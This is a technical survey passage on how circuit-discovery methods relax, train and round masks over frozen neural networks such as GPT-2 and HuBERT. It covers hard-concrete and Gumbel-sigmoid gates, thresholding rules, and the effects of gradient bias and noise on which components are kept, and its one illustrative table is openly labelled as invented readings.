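Circuit search took its relaxations from work on shrinking networks, where the weights usually train along with the gates. Circuit search freezes the weights, which creates new reasons to prefer one relaxation over another, but few papers state such a reason and hardly any test one.

### What a half-open gate does to a frozen model

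Suppose a number that the model uses later starts at 0, head C adds 2 to it, and head D subtracts 1. The model answers correctly when the number is 1, so the loss is 0 with both gates open. A soft mask can also produce 1 by setting C's gate to 0.5 and D's to 0, which lowers the sum of the gates from 2 to 0.5. A binary mask needs D to produce 1, because C alone gives either 2 or 0. Rounding the soft mask therefore produces a wrong circuit, whether C's gate rounds to 0 or 1.

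If the weights were also being trained, training could halve C's output while its gate opened fully, and C alone would then be enough. That would be a good smaller network but a poor explanation of the original, in which D corrects C. In a frozen model, only the gate can halve C's output, so its half-open value hides the model's need for D, and the error appears when the researcher rounds the mask.

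A circuit has to be binary because it is a claim that certain components are enough when all the others are ablated. A gate of 0.6 doesn't show whether its component is in the circuit. Researchers also test circuits by inverting the mask, to see whether the model fails without the selected components. Inverting a binary mask removes the circuit and restores everything else, but a gate of 0.5 is still 0.5 after inversion, so its component works at half strength in both the circuit and its complement.

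The ablation value determines how far a half-open gate moves the model from its normal operation. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, compared the normal and replaced activations on the edges of GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.996 for counterfactual values and 0.943 for mean values. If the two activations also have the same length, these similarities imply the following changes, relative to the size of the normal activation:

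| Ablation value | Change with the gate at 0 | Change with the gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9% | 4% |
| Mean | 34% | 17% |
| Zero | 100% | 50% |

Yu and colleagues conclude from the high similarities that counterfactual and mean values leave too much information in place, so they use zeros instead. But a counterfactual input is supposed to differ from the original only in the detail that matters for the task, so a small difference may still contain everything the task depends on. Counterfactual values also benefit soft gates by keeping the model close to its normal operation during training.

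Under zero ablation, half-open gates can also leave the task loss unchanged. GPT-2 rescales the input of every attention layer and MLP block to a standard size, a step called layer normalisation. If every edge into a block has a gate of 0.5 and the ablation value is zero, the total input is halved, but the rescaling restores it and the block's output stays the same. The L1 penalty on those gates therefore falls by half without removing any information from the block's input. Counterfactual values prevent this because mixing in a different activation changes more than the input's size.

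Other kinds of normalisation cause problems when the model is frozen. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages stored during training. Lepori and colleagues replaced it in their residual networks because those averages do not fit a network with parts removed. They also trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, because it makes a model more robust to losing a subnetwork. They could make these changes because they trained the models themselves, but a researcher studying an existing model has to accept its normalisation and training history.

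Even with frozen weights, a component can matter differently in the circuit than in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single edges from four of their circuits and from the full GPT-2 small. Edges that were important in the model were also important in the circuit, but some edges whose removal had no effect in the model had a small effect in the circuit. They suggest that the circuit may lack backup components and advise checking any finding on the full model.

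### Hard-concrete gates, from weights to edges

Subnetwork probing, which Cao and colleagues used to test what a frozen BERT already captures, puts a hard-concrete gate on each weight. Lepori and colleagues trace this kind of random mask to the pruning method of Louizos and colleagues. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* then moved the gates from weights to whole nodes, such as attention heads, and gave masked nodes activations from corrupted inputs instead of zeros. It used this version as a baseline for its own method, ACDC, which did better.

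Bhaskar and colleagues used hard-concrete gates on edges for Edge Pruning. They took the formulation from CoFi, a method for compressing language models, and from Louizos and colleagues. They justify it by noting that the L0 term is not differentiable, which explains why they needed a relaxation but not why they chose this one. They did not compare Edge Pruning with other mask-learning methods because ACDC had already outperformed those.

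Their gates use the same stretch as those of Louizos and colleagues, from −0.1 to 1.1, and the same constant of 2/3. In the published formula, however, the constant has a different role:

s = sigmoid((2/3)·(log u − log(1 − u)) + ℓ)

Louizos and colleagues divide both the noise and the logit by 2/3, whereas this formula multiplies the noise by 2/3 and leaves the logit alone. The formula is therefore equivalent to using a temperature of τ = 3/2 with a rescaled logit. *Cache Me If You Can* also gives its temperature as 3/2, so that number may be τ rather than its reciprocal. If the program follows the formula, an undecided gate (ℓ = 0) is partly open, meaning strictly between 0 and 1, in 95% of draws, compared with 66% at the usual settings. Counterfactual ablation limits the harm because a partly open edge changes its activation only slightly.

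Edge Pruning also uses an unusually high learning rate for its gates. On GPT-2, it trains for 3,000 steps with Adam at a rate of 0.8 or 1. At 0.8, a logit can fall from 3 to −3 in about eight steps if successive gradients have the same sign. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain this rate, but it fits the finding of Gallego-Posada and colleagues that hard-concrete gates need a high learning rate to separate.

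Edge Pruning controls the size of the circuit with the penalty

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

Here s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed), t is a target, and λ₁ and λ₂ are multipliers that grow while s is below t. The target rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 steps. Sparsity usually ends slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1. Sparsity cannot exceed 1, so the pressure to remove edges lasts until training stops. The size of the circuit therefore depends on the length of the run as well as the target.

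Gates on edges alone did not produce very sparse circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this by adding a gate for each node and multiplying it by the gate of each edge that leaves the node, so closing one node gate removes all those edges. The node gate also receives the combined gradient of its edges, which may give a clearer signal than the gradient of any single edge.

Edge Pruning's circuits were much more faithful than those of earlier methods. In a test on indirect object identification with 200 training examples, each method removed about 96.6% of the edges. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for edge attribution patching. Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which gives 0.69. With 100,000 examples, its divergence fell to 0.20, and the run took about 51 minutes on one GPU. ACDC needed more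 than 11 hours for 400 examples.

In CodeLlama-13B, Edge Pruning found a circuit that evaluates Boolean expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit has 1,041 edges, or 0.03% of the total, and was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run on this model took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

### Gumbel-sigmoid gates with hard samples

Csordás and colleagues round their sampled gates so that a mask cannot rescale frozen weights, the same problem as with heads C and D but for single weights. This is a reason to use binary gates, but not to sample them, since a deterministic threshold would also prevent rescaling. They did not compare sampled gates with thresholded ones.

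One of their experiments shows why binary masks are useful for explanation. They trained networks to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, and learned a mask for each. They then inverted the first mask, which removed every weight it had selected. In a feedforward network, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second was still 94%. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, the accuracies after removal were 2% and 100%. The networks had evidently learned the same operation twice, with largely separate weights. Gates with values between 0 and 1 would have made this result less clear, because the weights they control would have stayed partly active after the inversion.

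Yu and colleagues' method, DiscoGP, puts the same kind of gate on both weights and edges, and a removed weight or edge contributes zero. They cite earlier mask-learning papers but give no reason for their choice of relaxation and no value for the temperature. Hard samples are useful in DiscoGP, however, because its objective requires the circuit to reproduce the model's answers and the inverted mask to perform at chance. With rounded gates, each component belongs to exactly one of these two networks at every training step.

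Yu and colleagues also used their gates to imitate two older approaches, one with a gate for each weight and one with a single gate for all the weights in a node. This varies the unit being gated while keeping the relaxation the same. The table gives the results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where guessing between the two names gives 50% accuracy.

| What each gate controls | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
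|---|---|---|---|---|
| A node | 71.05% | 83.9% | Not gated | 99.2% |
| A weight | 1.87% | 93.6% | Not gated | 98.4% |
| An edge | Not gated | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| A weight or an edge | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |

All four masks preserve the behaviour, but the choice of unit to gate can greatly change the resulting explanation of the model, even when the relaxation is the same. With gates on weights, fewer than 2% of the weights remain, yet almost every node seems to take part. Gates on edges remove four out of five nodes.

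ACDC reached only 51.6% in the same experiment with 2.45% of the edges. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the search method, because ACDC chooses edges with counterfactual ablation. Yu and colleagues tested its circuit by setting all other edges to zero, which ACDC had not done during its search.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, September 2026) applies DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn speech into internal representations. It uses DiscoGP's relaxation and cites the same line of earlier work. Since these models do not output words, each needs an extra layer to classify its representations, and the paper tests both trained and random versions of this layer.

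They also searched for circuits in encoders with random weights. The table gives test accuracy for classifying a spoken word as one of ten keywords or as none of them.

| What the researchers tested | HuBERT | Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full pretrained encoder, trained classifier | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| DiscoGP circuit, trained classifier | 91.4% | 94.1% |
| DiscoGP circuit, random classifier | 93.9% | 94.1% |
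| DiscoGP circuit in a random encoder, random classifier | 79.7% | 78.1% |

The weights in the last row are untrained, so the accuracy comes entirely from the choice of mask. Wei and colleagues emphasise the gap between the last two rows (14 points for HuBERT and 16 for Wav2Vec 2.0) as evidence that pretraining put useful circuits into the models. The gap supports that conclusion, but the 79.7% shows how much accuracy training a mask alone can produce, even when hard samples prevent the mask from rescaling weights.

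The Wav2Vec 2.0 circuits are also more accurate than the full encoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that the additional mask training works somewhat like fine-tuning, or that masking removes noisy parameters. Either effect would be welcome in a compressed model, but a circuit that outperforms the encoder does not reproduce its behaviour faithfully, which is a problem if the aim is to explain the original encoder.

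### Continuous sparsification in frozen models

Lepori and colleagues chose continuous sparsification because of the results Savarese and colleagues got when they compared it with random gates for pruning. Lepori and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on frozen models.

They wanted to know whether a network that learns a combined rule has a separate subnetwork for each part. For example, the rule might be that one shape is inside another and the two are touching. They trained a mask over the weights for each part of the rule, then removed the selected weights to see whether the network could still compute the other part.

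Most of the settings also come from Savarese and colleagues, including the rise of 1/τ to 200 over 90 epochs and the λ of 10⁻⁸. But λ can have a different effect here because Lepori and colleagues trained the masks with Adam. At a logit of 0.05 and τ = 1, the penalty's gradient is only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which would hardly move the logit under ordinary gradient descent. Adam, however, divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the loss does not depend on the weight, each step lowers the logit by about a fifth of the learning rate. At 0.01, the higher of the two rates they tried, the logit would reach zero in about 25 steps. Any noise from the loss gradient would make the penalty's effect much smaller, so the penalty mainly removes weights that do not affect the loss.

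The starting logits they tried range from −0.05 to 0.1, so every gate starts between 0.49 and 0.52, and each masked weight in the frozen model starts at about half its usual size. In the residual networks, the new normalisation may have made this less harmful. It computes its averages from the current image, so it restores the scale if all the weights in the layer before it are halved, which batch normalisation with stored averages would not do.

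For each trained model and each part of the rule, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of starting logit, learning rate and first layer to mask. Among the combinations that gave a subnetwork with at least 90% accuracy, they picked the one whose subnetwork, when removed, did the most damage to its own part of the rule relative to the other part. This criterion measures the separation they were looking for, so selecting by it makes them more likely to find that separation. Measuring the results on separate test data does not remove this bias, but their controls help in judging its effect. Three of the patterns they found in ResNet-50 did not differ significantly from those in randomly initialised networks, while their other main results did.

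*Circuit Compositions* applies continuous sparsification to the outputs of single neurons in attention and feed-forward modules, rather than to weights. A gate blends each neuron's activation with its mean over the task's data (mean ablation) or, in a second set of experiments, with zero. The model is a small encoder-decoder transformer that edits strings, for example by reversing them or placing the second of two strings before the first ("prepend"). The gates start at about 0.5, so under mean ablation each neuron's activation initially varies about half as much as usual across inputs. The largest value of 1/τ is between 100 and 300, and training lasts 300 to 500 epochs.

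The paper contrasts its deterministic gates with the sampled gates of Edge Pruning and subnetwork probing, and presents determinism as a key advantage. As evidence, it reports that five circuits for "prepend", trained with different random seeds, contained exactly the same neurons. Chance cannot explain this agreement, because each circuit kept 39% of the neurons, and two random masks of that size would share only about 24% of the neurons that either one kept.

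However, all the gates start from the same logit, so the seed changes little apart from the order of the training examples. The test shows that this order did not affect the final mask, but the model could still have other circuits for the task. *Circuit Compositions* also did not test whether a sampled method would be less stable on the same model. Even without random gates, the circuit depends on the ablation value. Mean and zero ablation gave circuits of similar sizes but with noticeably different neurons, especially for operations on a single string.

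### Deterministic thresholds

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro use deterministic thresholds instead. These suit a frozen model because they avoid half-open gates and sampling noise, but the model cannot adapt when gates near the threshold flip.

### Comparison or inheritance?

The table summarises what led to the choice of relaxation in eight studies that learn masks over frozen models.

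| Work | Relaxation | What the gates control | Ablation value | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Hard-concrete | Weights | Zero | Pruning method of Louizos and colleagues |
| *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* | Hard-concrete | Nodes | Activation from a corrupted input | Adapted from Cao and colleagues |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Hard-concrete | Edges, with an extra gate per node | Counterfactual | CoFi and Louizos and colleagues |
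| Csordás and colleagues | Gumbel-sigmoid, rounded | Weights | Zero | Argument that soft gates could change the function |
| Yu and colleagues | Gumbel-sigmoid, rounded | Weights and edges | Zero | Earlier mask papers; no reason stated |
| Wei and colleagues | Gumbel-sigmoid, rounded | Weights and edges | Zero | DiscoGP |
| Lepori and colleagues | Continuous sparsification | Weights | Zero | Pruning results of Savarese and colleagues |
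| *Circuit Compositions* | Continuous sparsification | Neurons | Mean or zero | Determinism, with a test of stability across seeds |

Five of the eight papers took their relaxation from earlier work without saying why they preferred it to the alternatives. Csordás and colleagues argue for their choice, and *Circuit Compositions* tests its own method but doesn't compare it with others. Only Lepori and colleagues rely on a comparison between relaxations, and that comparison mostly used networks whose weights were being trained along with the masks. Li and Janson's experiment with uniform gradient sampling is more relevant because it used a frozen GPT-2, but it included only one of the three relaxations in the table, hard-concrete gates.

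Reusing a relaxation that already works can be reasonable, because it lets researchers concentrate on the model, and most of these papers are about circuits, not gradient estimators. But this reuse makes a relaxation's popularity weak evidence of its quality. Hard-concrete gates did worse than ACDC when they controlled nodes and better when they controlled edges, so the success of a search can depend heavily on choices other than the relaxation.

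Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, which produces models whose circuits are known. Edge Pruning recovered the correct edges for both of the programs that Bhaskar and colleagues tried, and continuous sparsification recovered the correct neurons in *Circuit Compositions*. Since both methods succeeded, these tests cannot rank them. For the program that reverses a list, Bhaskar and colleagues at first found it easy to set the penalty too weak or too strong, and solved this by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 they used for the other program. In a compiled model, a researcher can adjust the settings until the result matches the known circuit, but this is not possible in an ordinary language model, where the correct circuit is unknown.

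## How is a trained soft mask turned into a fixed set of components?

Training a mask produces a logit for every component, but a circuit is a list of components, so a researcher needs a rule that sets each gate to 0 or 1. The choice of rule can change how many components remain and whether the circuit works.

### Removing the noise from a hard-concrete gate

After training, Louizos and colleagues replace each random gate with a fixed value:

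ẑ = min(1, max(0, sigmoid(ℓ)·(ζ − γ) + γ))

This rule uses the stretched and clipped gate without the noise or the temperature. With γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, the gate is 0 when sigmoid(ℓ) is below 1/12, or when ℓ is below −log 11, about −2.40. The rule removes a component at this threshold even though, during training at τ = 2/3, its gate was non-zero in sigmoid(−2.40 + 1.60), or 31%, of draws and had an average value of 0.10.

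A gate with ℓ = −2 has a sigmoid of 0.119 and a fixed value of 0.119 × 1.2 − 0.1, or about 0.04. A compressed network can keep this value, because a program can multiply it into the component's weights. A circuit either includes an attention head or leaves it out, so the researcher has to round the value to 0 or 1. Counting every non-zero gate as open raises the head from 4% of its normal output to 100%, while a threshold of 0.5 removes the head.

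Many rules amount to a cutoff on the logit, but the cutoffs differ. For a hard-concrete gate at the usual settings, they are:

| Rule | Keeps the component when ℓ is above |
|---|---|
| The noise-free value is not zero | −2.40 |
| The gate was non-zero in more than half of training draws | −1.60 |
| The noise-free value is above 0.5 | 0 |
| The gate is more likely to be exactly 1 than exactly 0 | 0 |
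| The logit is positive | 0 |

The noise-free rule has two versions. Savarese and colleagues describe it as setting the uniform random number to its average, 0.5, which removes the noise but leaves τ in the formula. The gate then closes at ℓ = −1.60, rather than at −2.40 as it does without τ. The version with τ therefore removes a component with ℓ = −2, while the version without τ keeps it with a gate value of 0.04.

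Voita and colleagues set each gate to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. This rule ignores draws between 0 and 1. For example, it closes a gate with ℓ = −1, which is fully closed in 35% of draws, fully open in 7% and partly open in the other 58%. The choice of rule hardly mattered in their translation models because nearly every gate ended almost fully open or closed, so any of the cutoffs in the table would select much the same heads.

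Li and Ji (2019), in *L0-ARM*, trained Bernoulli gates with an unbiased estimator that compares the losses of two binary masks built from the same random numbers. They removed components with a keep probability of 0.5 or less. The keep probabilities split into two spikes near 0 and 1 during training, and moving the threshold had a negligible effect on size and accuracy. They multiplied each remaining component by its keep probability, so a gate with p = 0.6 ends at 0.6, even though it only took the values 0 and 1 in training. For a circuit, the researcher would set it to 1.

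Masks trained with a deterministic threshold need no conversion. *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021) trains its masks over a frozen BERT this way, using one global threshold.

### Choosing the size or the loss first

Another option is to keep the K components with the largest logits. This guarantees the size of the set, and K can apply to the whole model or to each layer. *Sparse Binary Transformers for Multivariate Time Series Modeling* (2023) keeps a fixed share of the weights in every layer, ranked by the absolute value of a trained score. A quota per layer prevents any layer from becoming empty, but it also keeps components in layers that the task may not need.

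Bhaskar and colleagues use the trained mask to set the circuit's size. They average all the gate values, then search for the threshold at which the share of gates rounded to 1 equals that average. Suppose ten gates end at 1, 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and four zeros. They add up to 3, so the rule keeps three components, while a threshold of 0.5 would keep two. The third component is one of the two with gates at 0.3, so a tiny difference between those gates determines which one enters the circuit.

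Edge Pruning's thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. If these thresholds apply to the noise-free mask values, they correspond to logits from about −1.1 to 1.1. Edge Pruning's learning rate is high enough that a logit can cross this range in about three training steps, so which components near the threshold are kept may depend on when training stops.

The extra node gates in Edge Pruning complicate the count of working edges. If an edge's own gate and its node's gate are both 0.6, the edge carries 36% of its normal signal during training. Applying a threshold of 0.5 opens both gates, and the edge then carries its full signal. Matching the average gate value therefore does not guarantee the same number of working edges.

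A researcher can also fix the loss and search for the size. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses a deterministic threshold in training, then uses bisection to find the number of nodes, k, at which the circuit's loss equals a target, usually 0.15. This k sometimes "diverges substantially" from the number of open gates at the end of training. The loss measured for the trained mask then does not apply to the final circuit, which has a different set of nodes.

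Bisection works reliably only if the loss falls steadily as k grows, but adding a component can raise the loss. The ranking is also less reliable when k is far from the size the mask was trained to reach. Two useful components might have logits of 5 and 9 because one received larger gradients early in training, so the difference is weak evidence about which to remove first.

The same method ends by fitting a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores. The OpenAI team added this correction because the binary circuits were often poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match their accuracy. They acknowledge that it may not be justified in general. The correction can lower the loss without improving the choice of components, so a comparison before and after rounding should apply it to both masks or to neither.

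Some selected components may be disconnected from the input or the output. The training objective of DiscoGP does not require a connected circuit, so *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* adds a graph search that removes nodes and edges with no path from the input or no path to the output. Removing a component with no path to the output cannot change the prediction, but a component with no path from the input might still send a constant produced by its biases, so the loss is worth measuring again after this step.

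### When sampled masks work but the fixed mask fails

Savarese and colleagues found that whether a pruned network works can depend on the rule used to fix its mask. They trained hard-concrete gates on image classifiers and fixed the mask with the noise-free rule. The pruned networks performed poorly, with accuracy close to chance when more than 90% of the weights were removed. They then sampled several masks from the trained gates and kept the one that performed best. This produced "drastic improvements" at high sparsity, although the method still did worse than competing methods.

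The training objective helps explain the difference. It rewards a low average loss over random masks, whereas the noise-free rule picks a single mask that training may rarely or never have sampled. Suppose a task needs at least one of ten interchangeable heads to be more than half open, and all ten logits are −1. Each gate exceeds 0.5 in 27% of draws, so at least one does in 96% of draws, and the average loss is low. But without noise all ten gates fall below 0.5, so a cut at 0.5 closes them all and the circuit fails.

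With more gates, the fixed mask can be one that training would almost never sample. If 100 gates have logits just below −2.40, the noise-free rule closes them all, but only about one training draw in 10¹⁶ would do the same.

The rule also changes the strength of components that it leaves partly open. A gate with ℓ = −2 averages 0.14 in training but is then fixed at 0.04. If a layer contains many such gates, its output may shrink to less than a third of what later layers were trained on. Savarese and colleagues suggest that the gap between training and inference is the obstacle. Both effects are consistent with this, but their result does not show how much each contributes.

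In those experiments, the weights were trained for another 40 epochs after the mask was fixed. Circuit search doesn't include this further training, so checking the rule used to fix the mask is more important there.

When a circuit is chosen as the best of several sampled masks, some components with intermediate mask values are included by chance, so their presence is weak evidence that they are necessary. Sampling is also less useful when good masks are rare. If one sample in ten works, ten samples have a 65% chance of including a good one, but if one in a thousand works, the chance is 1%. The lowest loss among many samples is partly due to luck, so the researcher should choose the mask on one set of examples and report its loss on another.

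### How large are the gaps in practice?

The clearest measurements come from image classifiers, such as the Wide ResNet that lost all its sparsity when Gale and colleagues set its gates to their noise-free values. At the usual settings, a gate that is zero in 10% of random draws has a logit of 0.60 and a noise-free value of 0.67. If every gate is like this, 90% of the weights are expected to be non-zero during training, but the final network keeps all of them. *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (2019), which used the original code of Louizos and colleagues, also reports that their method failed to sparsify a Wide ResNet.

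The gap after rounding can also be small. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports a minimal gap on handwritten digits and similar image datasets for networks that learn which logic operation each unit should perform. These networks choose operations instead of components, so the result shows only that rounding a relaxed choice is not always harmful.

Circuit papers give less information about the size of the gap. Bhaskar and colleagues report KL divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, but these are for circuits after rounding, so they do not show how much better the soft masks were. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls its change in size substantial but gives no number. Reporting the loss and size just before rounding would take little extra computation and make such results easier to interpret.

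### Checking a conversion

The following checks use only the trained logits and some extra forward passes on held-out examples:

1. Plot a histogram of the noise-free gate values. Two spikes at 0 and 1 mean that most rules will agree. A large group in between means that the rule will determine part of the circuit.
2. Measure the loss and size of the soft mask, then of the binary mask. For size, record the sum of the gate values, the number of non-zero gates and the number of components kept. Count again after removing disconnected components.
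3. Sample about 100 masks, and measure their loss both as sampled and after rounding each one. Compare the fixed mask with this range. For a deterministic method, skip this step.
4. Move the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.7, and record the loss, the size and the components that change.
5. To compare relaxations, rank the components from each and keep the same number. Repeat this for several sizes, because one method may be better for small circuits and another for large ones.

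Step 5 matters because the same threshold can give circuits of very different sizes. If one method keeps 60 edges and another keeps 90, the second may have a lower loss only because it keeps more edges.

The readings below are invented to show how the checks work together. They are for a frozen model with 1,000 edges and hard-concrete gates at the usual settings. In the histogram, 60 gates are at 1, 840 are at 0 and 100 are near 0.22, which corresponds to a logit of −1.

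| Mask (invented readings) | Edges | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled as in training, average of 100 | 152 non-zero | 0.21 |
| Sampled and rounded at 0.5, average of 100 | 92 | 0.24 |
| Noise-free values, not rounded | 160 non-zero | 0.26 |
| Noise-free values, cut at 0.5 | 60 | 0.90 |
| Noise-free values, cut at 0.1 | 160 | 0.20 |

Rounding alone does little damage here, since rounded samples are only 0.03 worse than soft ones. The failure comes from closing all 100 undecided edges at once. A typical rounded sample keeps about 27 of them, and fewer than one in a trillion would keep none. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 restores the loss but keeps all 100 edges, when far fewer may be enough.

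The researcher could next keep the 60 open edges, add 27 of the undecided ones at random, and repeat this several times. If the divergence is always close to 0.24, the undecided edges are largely interchangeable, and training for longer or with a higher learning rate for the gates might separate their logits. If the divergence varies widely between random selections, particular combinations matter, and the selections with lower divergence are a useful starting point for a further search.

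If the rounded samples also had a divergence of 0.90 while the soft samples stayed at 0.21, the problem would instead be that the model depends on partly open gates, as in the earlier example where half of head C's output replaced the correction from head D. A new cutoff would probably not help, because the trained solution uses values that no binary mask can reproduce. The researcher would have to train again with gates closer to binary, for example by rounding the samples in the forward pass.

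## How do bias and variance change which components are kept?

A gradient error matters to a circuit researcher only if it changes which components are kept. Both variance and bias can have this effect, and the pair of interchangeable heads is a useful example because its best masks are easy to work out by hand.

### Noise decides between two interchangeable heads

Either head can do the job alone, so the objective is

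(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + λ(z₁ + z₂)

with λ between 0 and 1. As before, the best mask keeps exactly one head, and the objective does not favour either of them.

Suppose both gates are deterministic, start equal and can take any value from 0 to 1. The slope for z₁ is λ − (1 − z₂), and the slope for z₂ is λ − (1 − z₁). The gates receive the same gradient, so they move together until each reaches 1 − λ, where both slopes are 0. At λ = 0.2 they stop at 0.8, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps both heads. At λ = 0.6 they stop at 0.4, and the threshold removes both. The objective is then 1, whereas keeping one head would give 0.6. Rounding keeps both heads when λ is below 0.5 and neither when it is above, so it never finds the best mask, which keeps one head.

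The stopping point is a saddle. Moving both gates by 0.1 in the same direction raises the objective by 0.01, while moving them by 0.1 in opposite directions lowers it by 0.01. Any small difference between the gates therefore grows, at a speed that depends on τ. For sigmoid gates with λ = 0.2, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 needs about 1,800 steps to widen a difference of 0.001 to 0.1 at τ = 1, and about 20 steps at τ = 0.1. Real heads are never exactly equal, so continuous sparsification will usually select one as its gates sharpen, and it will select the same one every time if the data and starting point are the same.

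Sampled gates break the tie at random. At λ = 0.2 and keep probabilities of 0.8, exactly one head is open in 32% of draws. If only head 1 is open, its slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which raises its logit, while head 2 has a slope of 0.2, which lowers its logit. Head 1 is then slightly more likely to be the open one next time. These small advantages accumulate until one gate opens and the other closes. Over many random seeds, each head is kept about half the time.

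Two runs can therefore produce different masks without either having failed. Suppose a task depends on ten such pairs, and every run finds a best mask with one head from each. Two runs will agree on about five pairs, so they share 5 of the 15 heads that at least one of them keeps. This ratio, called the intersection over union (IoU) or Jaccard index, is about 0.33 here.

Noise can also lead to a worse choice, even if the gradient estimator is unbiased at every step. Suppose head 1 alone still gives a loss of 0, but head 2 alone gives 0.05. With the exact gradient and equal starting gates, head 1 is kept. With noisy gradients, head 2's gate sometimes becomes the larger one and head 1's gate closes. Reopening head 1 would then lower the loss by only 0.05 and add 0.2 to the penalty, so even an exact gradient would keep it closed.

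### Bias can keep both heads or neither

In the example so far, the loss is linear in each gate, so the slopes at partly open values are not misleading. Now suppose the heads add their outputs together, and the model needs a total of at least 1:

max(0, 1 − z₁ − z₂)²

All four binary masks have the same loss as before, so the best mask still keeps one head. But the methods now disagree, even when they start from equal gates and use the same λ of 0.2:

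| Gradient | Where the gates settle | Heads kept at a threshold of 0.5 | Final objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient plus sampling noise | One near 1, the other near 0 | One | 0.2 |
| Deterministic sigmoid at a fixed temperature | 0.45 each | Neither | 1 |
| Straight-through on Bernoulli samples | About 0.68 each | Both | 0.4 |

The deterministic gates settle at a sum of 0.9, which is almost enough for the model and has a lower penalty than one fully open gate. Every split of 0.9 between them is equally good, so small differences no longer grow. With the straight-through gradient, the problem is instead that opening one head creates no extra pressure to close the other. The loss has a non-zero slope only when both gates are closed, so both heads always have the same average gradient, −2(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

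The exact gradient for head 1 is −(1 − p₂), which depends only on how often head 2 is open. This dependence pushes the gates apart. REINFORCE estimates this gradient without bias, and uniform gradient sampling comes close to it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 contains heads that resemble the unequal pair. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* recounts that Wang and colleagues, who introduced the indirect object identification task in 2022, found "backup name-mover heads" in the model. These heads are largely inactive in normal use but take over when researchers ablate the name-mover heads that usually promote the correct name.

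While a primary head is open, closing its backup barely affects performance. Closing the primary head may also have little effect, because the backup takes over. A noisy search could therefore keep the primary head in one run and the backup in another. The circuit with the backup might give the right answers while relying on a head that does little in the intact model. This is a deduction from the two-head example, and testing it would require comparing individual heads across seeds.

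Redundancy in this task also goes beyond backup heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran DiscoGP once, then ran it again with a penalty on every edge that the first circuit had used:

(1/|E|)·Σ sigmoid(ℓₑ), summed over the edges e of the first circuit

where |E| is the total number of edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate, yet they shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%. The paper describes this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, so the real overlap is about twice the chance level, but still tiny. The search also found a circuit with just three edges, and after the removal of any one of them it could still find other good circuits.

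Interchangeable heads don't fully explain this result. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. If the circuits were simple backups for each other, the remaining one should have taken over. It may have failed to do so partly because DiscoGP trains what is left of the model after a circuit is removed to fail, and because what is left includes thousands of edges that can interfere. The experiment shows that very different masks can work, but because it penalises overlap, it does not show how often ordinary seeds lead to such different masks.

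### Components that help only at partial strength

Gradient errors can also change a mask when no components are interchangeable. The gradient formulas imply three ways this can happen, although no experiment appears to have tracked individual components to observe them.

The first involves two components. P is the earlier gate with a loss of (z − 0.4)², which helps when partly open but does harm when fully open. Q adds 0.05(1 − z) to the loss. Q is useful at full strength, while P should be removed. Suppose a researcher raises λ until only one component should remain.

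With deterministic sigmoid gates at a fixed temperature, Q's gate closes once λ exceeds 0.05. P's gate settles at 0.4 − λ/2, which is 0.37 at λ = 0.06. If the researcher keeps the component with the highest logit, P is kept and the total loss is 0.36 + 0.05 = 0.41. Keeping Q instead would give a loss of 0.16. P's gate stays partly open after Q's closes because the loss falls steeply as P's gate starts to open, even though opening it fully makes the model worse.

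Straight-through gradients on Bernoulli samples lead to the same mistake, and soft Gumbel and hard-concrete gates at their usual temperatures also tend to. With a deterministic threshold, P's gate would flip between open and closed, and would be open at about 37% of the steps.

The closest measurement comes from Li and Janson's experiment, in which many hard-concrete logits were undecided. Bias could explain this, but it may not be the cause.

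### Components that need each other

Some components are useful only in combination. Suppose a computation passes through five edges in a row, and the loss is 0 if all five are open and 1 otherwise. At λ = 0.1, the loss plus the penalty on open edges is 0.5 if all five are kept and 1 if all five are removed, so the best mask keeps them.

If every gate starts with a keep probability of 0.5, the other four edges are all open in only one draw out of sixteen. Opening the fifth edge therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.0625, less than λ, so the average gradient closes all five gates. As each gate starts to close, the other edges become less useful. If the keep probability starts at 0.9, opening an edge lowers the expected loss by 0.66, and all five gates open.

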